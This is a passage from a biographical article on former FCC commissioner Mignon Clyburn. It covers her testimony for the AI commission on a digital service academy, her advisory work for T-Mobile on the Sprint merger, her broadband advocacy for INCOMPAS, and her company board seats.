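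These answers weakened the case for the academy as an emergency measure. Scholarships could produce graduates sooner because the universities already existed. The academy's advantages were the common culture Clyburn had described in 2020 and a steady long-term supply of civil servants.

Houlahan asked whether Congress could get similar results for less money by expanding ROTC programmes in science and engineering. Schmidt replied that ROTC trained military officers, while the academy would serve the civilian workforce. Clyburn promised to send the full cost later. She recalled a figure of $50,000 per student, without making clear what it covered, and then asked what it would cost to do nothing. If she meant $50,000 for a whole degree, the estimate was very low, since the military academies spend several times as much on each graduate.

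Work supplied the report's figures of $40 million to start the academy and about $16 million for the reserve corps. He added that the commission had not calculated the annual cost of the academy, a university it was asking Congress to found. Clyburn's question about the cost of inaction did not provide that estimate.

Houlahan also wondered about conflicts of interest if reservists moved between government and defence companies. Clyburn proposed vetting them and said the benefits were worth some of the risk.

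### Privacy, civil liberties and civil rights

The final report's proposals on civil liberties came from the whole commission. Clyburn belonged to the ethics group, but her opening statements at both hearings were about the workforce, so the proposals cannot be credited to her in particular.

The commissioners reasoned that Americans would accept AI in national security only if they had good grounds to trust it. They asked Congress to require the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI to assess the risks to privacy and civil rights before using important new AI systems that affected people in the United States. The agencies would also have to check the systems' effects afterwards. Independent centres would test sensitive systems, in case an agency overlooked faults in its own technology.

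Other recommendations concerned people AI had already harmed. If an algorithm wrongly flags a traveller at an airport, for example, the traveller may never learn why officers stopped them, which makes the decision hard to challenge. The commissioners wanted the attorney general to issue guidance on due process when the government relies on AI. They also proposed strengthening the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, so that it could examine AI.

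The commissioners favoured more use of AI in weapons, under human control. Work told the House that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons and that the United States should seek the same commitment from its rivals. However, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The Times Free Press noted that the commission's call for AI-enabled weapons went further than Google, Schmidt's former company, had been willing to go.

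At the March hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how he could explain the threat from AI to the people in his district. Clyburn answered with an everyday example about privacy. She had been pleased to receive a coupon at a shop's checkout, but became uneasy when advertisements began to follow her online activity. She realised that companies could make money from her habits and that someone could also use the information against her. Her answer reflected her background in consumer regulation, and was probably more useful to Kim than the other witnesses' warnings about distrust in government and trillion-dollar markets.

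Clyburn told Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, that many young people thought science was for other people, even though someone who designs a lipstick is doing science. For science education, she recommended after-school programmes, more support for teachers and attention to the cultural barriers facing women and underrepresented groups.

### Criticism of the commission's ties to industry

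Critics argued that a commission with so many technology executives would naturally recommend buying more technology. Tom Simonite's Wired article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), pointed out that members' companies competed for Pentagon contracts, including JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing project. Oracle and Amazon were fighting over JEDI in court when their executives joined the commission. Schmidt had also invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor.

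The public could not easily judge such conflicts. Newsio reported that people close to Schmidt said he had disclosed his investments to the government, but in a private filing. The commission also resisted opening its work to outsiders. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, sued it in 2019 for access to its records and meetings. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer records requests, and in June 2020 that it also had to follow the open-meetings law for advisory committees.

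In written answers in 2020, the commissioners argued for working closely with industry. They said the government needed American companies' help because those companies made many of the major breakthroughs in AI and spent far more on research than the federal government did. Schmidt told the House in 2021 that he no longer worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, but still held a large amount of its stock.

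The need for expertise justifies consulting the companies, but it is a weaker reason to let their executives help write the recommendations, since the government could have heard from them as witnesses. Some proposals clearly suited the industry, such as faster purchases of commercial AI. Others were less favourable to the largest firms. A national research facility would have given universities and start-ups access to computing power that few could afford, and the academy would have sent its graduates to work for the government for five years. Clyburn ran a consulting firm during this period and was not an executive at any of the four companies whose presence drew the criticism.

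### What became of the proposals

Congress adopted many of the commission's smaller ideas. Langevin counted 13 provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2021 that were based on its work, most of them about the AI workforce. The commission closed on October 1, 2021.

Congress did not create the commission's proposed university, although Lynch said at the March hearing that he would co-sponsor a bill by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to do so. In December 2022 lawmakers instead approved a Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy. It has no campus and pays for students to attend existing universities in return for work at the Defense Department, much like the scholarships that Clyburn had called insufficient in 2020. This was cheaper than building a university and avoided the seven-year wait.

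The reserve corps also won support from both parties. In July 2021 Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill under which technologists would serve 30 days a year. The bill did not become law, and as of 2026 neither the academy nor the corps exists in the form Clyburn presented to Congress.

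## Consulting, company boards and advisory work since 2018

Since leaving the FCC in June 2018, Clyburn has worked mainly as a consultant and company director. Her first new posts were at non-profits. According to The Hill's *Former FCC Dem to advise T-Mobile, Sprint on merger*, by February 2019 she had won a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, and joined the board of the Benton Foundation, which studies communications policy.

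In January 2019 she became president of MLC Strategies, her own consulting firm in Washington. Two of her engagements from that winter are public, one for INCOMPAS, a trade group of smaller network operators and internet companies, and one for T-Mobile. The T-Mobile work put her on the opposite side from consumer groups that had long considered her an ally.

### Advising T-Mobile on the Sprint merger

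In April 2018, T-Mobile and Sprint, then the third- and fourth-largest US mobile carriers, announced a merger worth about $26 billion. It would leave three national networks: Verizon, AT&T and the new T-Mobile. The two companies had explored a merger in 2014, while Clyburn was an FCC commissioner, but gave up after the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, made clear in meetings that they would struggle to persuade him. Gigi Sohn, who then worked for Wheeler, described those meetings to a House subcommittee (Sohn (2019), in *Testimony of Gigi B. Sohn*).

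Politico reported on February 4, 2019, that T-Mobile was paying Clyburn to help with the new attempt. She confirmed this to CNET, in remarks that Competition Policy International reprinted, and said she was advising the companies on how an "inclusive" 5G network could reach people without affordable broadband. She told The Hill that she would work through MLC Strategies and would not register as a lobbyist.

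T-Mobile was already paying a former Republican commissioner, Robert McDowell. Fierce Network's *Former FCC commissioner advising T-Mobile on Sprint merger* quoted analysts at New Street Research who doubted that Clyburn would change the odds of approval. Ethics rules still barred her from lobbying the FCC, and she had no close ties to the Justice Department's antitrust staff or the state attorneys general, where the analysts saw the greatest risk to the deal. Her reputation was probably more useful to T-Mobile in Congress, where many Democrats opposed the merger and a House hearing with both companies' executives was a week away.

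### The argument over prices

Consumer advocates objected mainly that the merger would raise prices. In an invented example, Sprint has 1,000 customers who each pay $50 a month and cost $30 to serve. If Sprint charges $2 more and 100 customers leave, it gains $1,800 a month from those who stay but loses $2,000 in profit from those who go, a net loss of $200. If 30 of the 100 switch to T-Mobile, which also earns $20 a month on each, a merged company would keep $600 of that lost profit and gain $400 from the same increase.

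Cost savings reduce the incentive to raise prices. If the merger cut the cost of serving each customer to $20, the company would lose $30 in profit on each customer who left, and the $2 increase would cost it $300. T-Mobile and Sprint argued that their combined airwaves would create so much capacity that prices would eventually fall. Much of the dispute was therefore about how large the savings would be and how closely the two companies competed.

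Scurato (2019) argued in *Written Testimony of Carmen Scurato*, on behalf of the campaign group Free Press, that T-Mobile and Sprint competed very closely. In a 2018 survey, 30 per cent of customers of T-Mobile's prepaid brand, Metro, and 34 per cent of those of Sprint's Boost reported incomes below $25,000. People of colour made up 56 per cent of T-Mobile's customers and 45 per cent of Sprint's. Scurato also feared that the merger would harm Lifeline, the subsidy Clyburn had championed. Most mobile companies in the programme had no network of their own and rented capacity from the large carriers, so the merger would leave them with one fewer supplier.

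Sohn pointed to Europe, where prices rose by 10 to 17 per cent after a similar merger in the Netherlands and by 14 to 20 per cent after one in Austria. She also cited a forecast that American prices would rise by up to 15 per cent. The forecast deserves some caution because it came from a filing by Dish, a satellite television company that was fighting the merger and later bought part of Sprint's business under the settlement.

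T-Mobile tried to answer the objection on the day Politico's story appeared. It promised the FCC that it would keep both companies' existing plans for three years unless it introduced better ones sooner, meaning plans that cost less or included more data. Scurato noted that a more expensive plan with more data could count as better. Eight days later, T-Mobile defined a better plan as the same plan with a lower price, more data for the same price, or both. This closed the most obvious loophole, but Sohn replied that the company could still raise fees or charge more for phones.

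### Clyburn's defence and her earlier record

Clyburn described the job as a continuation of her public work. In the Politico interview, which Fierce Network quoted, she said rural and poor communities needed 5G most and would get it only from companies committed to serving them. She believed T-Mobile and Sprint had made that commitment.

Her answer described where the network would reach and did not address the critics' worry about what it would cost. A 5G signal is of little use to a family that cannot pay for it, and three months later Clyburn herself told Congress that low-income and minority consumers were more likely to be offline because of the price of service.

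The critics also disputed the argument about coverage. T-Mobile had announced plans for a nationwide 5G network by 2020 before it agreed to buy Sprint, and Sohn argued that Sprint would add nothing to T-Mobile's existing rural coverage. In December 2019, four months before the merger closed, T-Mobile switched on a 5G network covering about 200 million people. T-Mobile did not need the merger to start building that network, though Sprint's airwaves later made it much faster.

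Clyburn's earlier record on mergers is mixed. As acting chair, she approved SoftBank's purchase of a controlling stake in Sprint, which kept Sprint as a separate competitor. Fierce Network reported that she had opposed AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011, but in her *Statement of Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn* (2011), issued when the Justice Department sued to stop that deal, she took no side and said the FCC was still reviewing it. In 2017 she voted against an FCC report that found effective competition in the mobile market. The Hill noted that her reason was falling investment in rural service. Doubts about competition among four carriers would normally be a reason to oppose a merger that left three, but her concern about rural investment might have led her to welcome T-Mobile's promises.

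### The revolving door

The technology site Motherboard called her new work lobbying and described it as one of many moves between the FCC and the companies it regulates. Meredith Attwell Baker, whom the Senate had confirmed alongside Clyburn in 2009, later lobbied for Comcast and the wireless industry. Ajit Pai had worked for Verizon before he joined the agency.

Motherboard asked Fight for the Future, Free Press and Public Knowledge about Clyburn, but none would comment on her specifically. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future said telecom lobbyists had a history of pretending that their goals helped the downtrodden. Matt Wood of Free Press criticised the rules, saying that former commissioners may have to wait a year or two before lobbying the FCC but can advise companies immediately.

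Clyburn's arrangement fitted that description. She could help T-Mobile decide what to tell regulators without contacting them herself. She may also have pressed the company to do more for poor customers, but neither her advice nor her fee is public, so outsiders cannot judge how much she achieved.

### How regulators decided

On July 26, 2019, the Justice Department and five states sued to block the merger and, the same day, filed a settlement that would let it proceed. They accepted much of the critics' case in their complaint, which described T-Mobile and Sprint as particularly close competitors for prepaid customers, who made up roughly 30 per cent of retail subscribers.

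The settlement was meant to replace Sprint with a new fourth carrier, Dish. T-Mobile and Sprint had to sell Dish some airwaves and Sprint's prepaid business, including Boost, and offer it at least 20,000 cell sites. T-Mobile also had to let Dish use its network for seven years while Dish built its own. Free Press predicted in *Department of Justice Signs off on T-Mobile's Sprint Takeover* (2019) that the country would still have only three viable national carriers.

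The FCC approved the merger on October 16, with three Republicans in favor and two Democrats against. In its order, it conceded that the deal would create "upward pricing pressure", the effect in the example above, but found that the benefits would outweigh it in some places, such as rural markets, according to Fox Business' *FCC approves T-Mobile-Sprint merger, requires Boost Mobile divestiture*. The majority also found that the merger would help close the digital divide, as Clyburn had argued. As a condition, the companies promised 5G coverage for 97 per cent of the population within three years and 99 per cent within six, the trade site Telecompetitor reported. The Democratic commissioners called the deal a disaster for consumers, according to WNYC's *FCC Clears T-Mobile/Sprint Merger Deal*.

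Other states had sued separately. A federal judge in New York ruled against them in February 2020, and the merger closed on April 1.

The planned fourth carrier did not last. Dish became part of EchoStar, which agreed in 2025 to sell airwaves to AT&T for $23 billion, as Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Paying $23 Billion for EchoStar Wireless Licenses* reported. The FCC (2026) approved that sale and another to SpaceX in May 2026. The Boost brand still exists but runs largely on AT&T's towers, so it depends on the owner of Cricket, a rival prepaid brand. PhoneArena concluded that only AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile remained national operators.

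Free Press was therefore right about the number of carriers. Sohn had given a similar warning, citing Austria, where regulators also tried to bring in a new competitor and failed. EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, said the company had met every construction deadline and was selling partly to settle the FCC's complaints about unused airwaves, so pressure from regulators also contributed to the outcome. The FCC expects SpaceX's satellite service for ordinary phones to provide new competition.

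### INCOMPAS and advice to Congress

On February 27, 2019, three weeks after the T-Mobile news, INCOMPAS announced that Clyburn would lead a campaign for better rural connections (Next TV's *Clyburn to Head INCOMPAS Connectivity Effort*). She said the contract did not conflict with her work on the merger (Griffis, 2019, *Clyburn Teams Up With Incompas On Hill Messaging Effort*).

In May 2019 she testified on a bill to spend $40 billion on broadband before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Frank Pallone, had recently chosen her for the NSCAI. *Written Testimony of Mignon L. Clyburn* (2019) described her as a former FCC commissioner and did not mention T-Mobile or INCOMPAS.

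Clyburn wanted the money to go first to places without a basic connection of 10 megabits per second. She told Congress to discard the FCC's coverage maps, because providers' own reports had made them unreliable, and to check new maps against data on actual subscribers. She supported awarding the money by reverse auction, in which the company requesting the smallest subsidy wins. An earlier auction had reduced the cost to just over $2,000 a location, compared with more than $6,000 under a programme without bidding.

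Some of her proposals would have helped her clients. She asked Congress to favour networks that could carry a gigabit per second in both directions, which usually means fibre. She also asked it to stop subsidised companies from unreasonably refusing to sell capacity to competitors. INCOMPAS's members could have used that capacity to reach customers, and T-Mobile could have used it to connect 5G masts. There was also a good public argument for this rule, since taxpayers would have paid for the lines.

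Other parts of the testimony drew more on her years in government. She asked Congress to override state laws that stopped towns from offering broadband, as she had voted to do in two states in 2015. She also opposed a proposal from Pai's FCC to remove from the Lifeline program most of the companies then serving its customers.

She continued to work for INCOMPAS during Joe Biden's presidency and fronted its BroadLand campaign, which urged the government to pay for new fibre networks rather than older, slower technology. Next TV's *Clyburn Heads New INCOMPAS BroadLand Broadband Campaign* pointed out that this could mean spending billions of dollars in areas that already had some service. In May 2022, as the campaign's co-chair, she welcomed a White House agreement with 20 internet providers on cheaper plans for low-income households (INCOMPAS (2022)).

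### The Biden transition and company boards

In November 2020 Biden's transition team chose Clyburn as one of four communications specialists to review the FCC, according to Multichannel News' *Latest Mignon Clyburn*. Such teams study an agency's budget, staff and pending decisions and brief the incoming administration, but they have no power over the agency. She did not return to the FCC afterwards.

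In the same month, she joined the board of RingCentral, which sells internet telephone services to businesses. The FCC regulates parts of that industry, including emergency calls, so the two roles briefly overlapped. Nothing on the public record suggests that she used the review to help the company.

| Company | Business | Clyburn's time as a director |
|---|---|---|
| Charah Solutions | Coal-ash disposal and other services for power companies | Spring 2019 to April 2023 |
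| Lionsgate | Film and television | From September 2020; since ended |
| RingCentral | Internet telephone and messaging services | Since November 2020 |
| Lionsgate Studios | Film and television production | From May 2024; since ended |
| Starz | Pay television and streaming | On the board in July 2026 |

The companies' pages disagree on some dates. Starz's *Board of Directors* gives September 2000 as Clyburn's starting date at Lionsgate, when she was still a utility regulator in South Carolina. This must be a misprint for 2020, the year given in both RingCentral's *Mignon Clyburn* and Lionsgate Studios' *Board of Directors*. Starz's page gives April 2019 as her starting date at Charah, while RingCentral's gives March.

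Lionsgate and Starz separated in May 2025. Starz refers to Clyburn's Lionsgate board seats in the past tense, which suggests that they ended with the split. In July 2026 she sat on two company boards, RingCentral's and Starz's, and served on the audit and governance committees at Starz.

### Statements on AI since 2021

Clyburn has said little publicly about AI since the NSCAI closed. In May 2024, she discussed AI's challenges and opportunities, her career and her work on open internet access on Madam Policy, a podcast from the law firm Bracewell (2024).

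She later joined a panel of former FCC leaders that debated AI and the universal service fund, which pays for Lifeline. Inside Towers' *USF, AI Draw Big Debates by MMTC FCC Former Leadership Panel* reported that she called the fund's financing "not sustainable" because the telephone revenue it depends on keeps shrinking.
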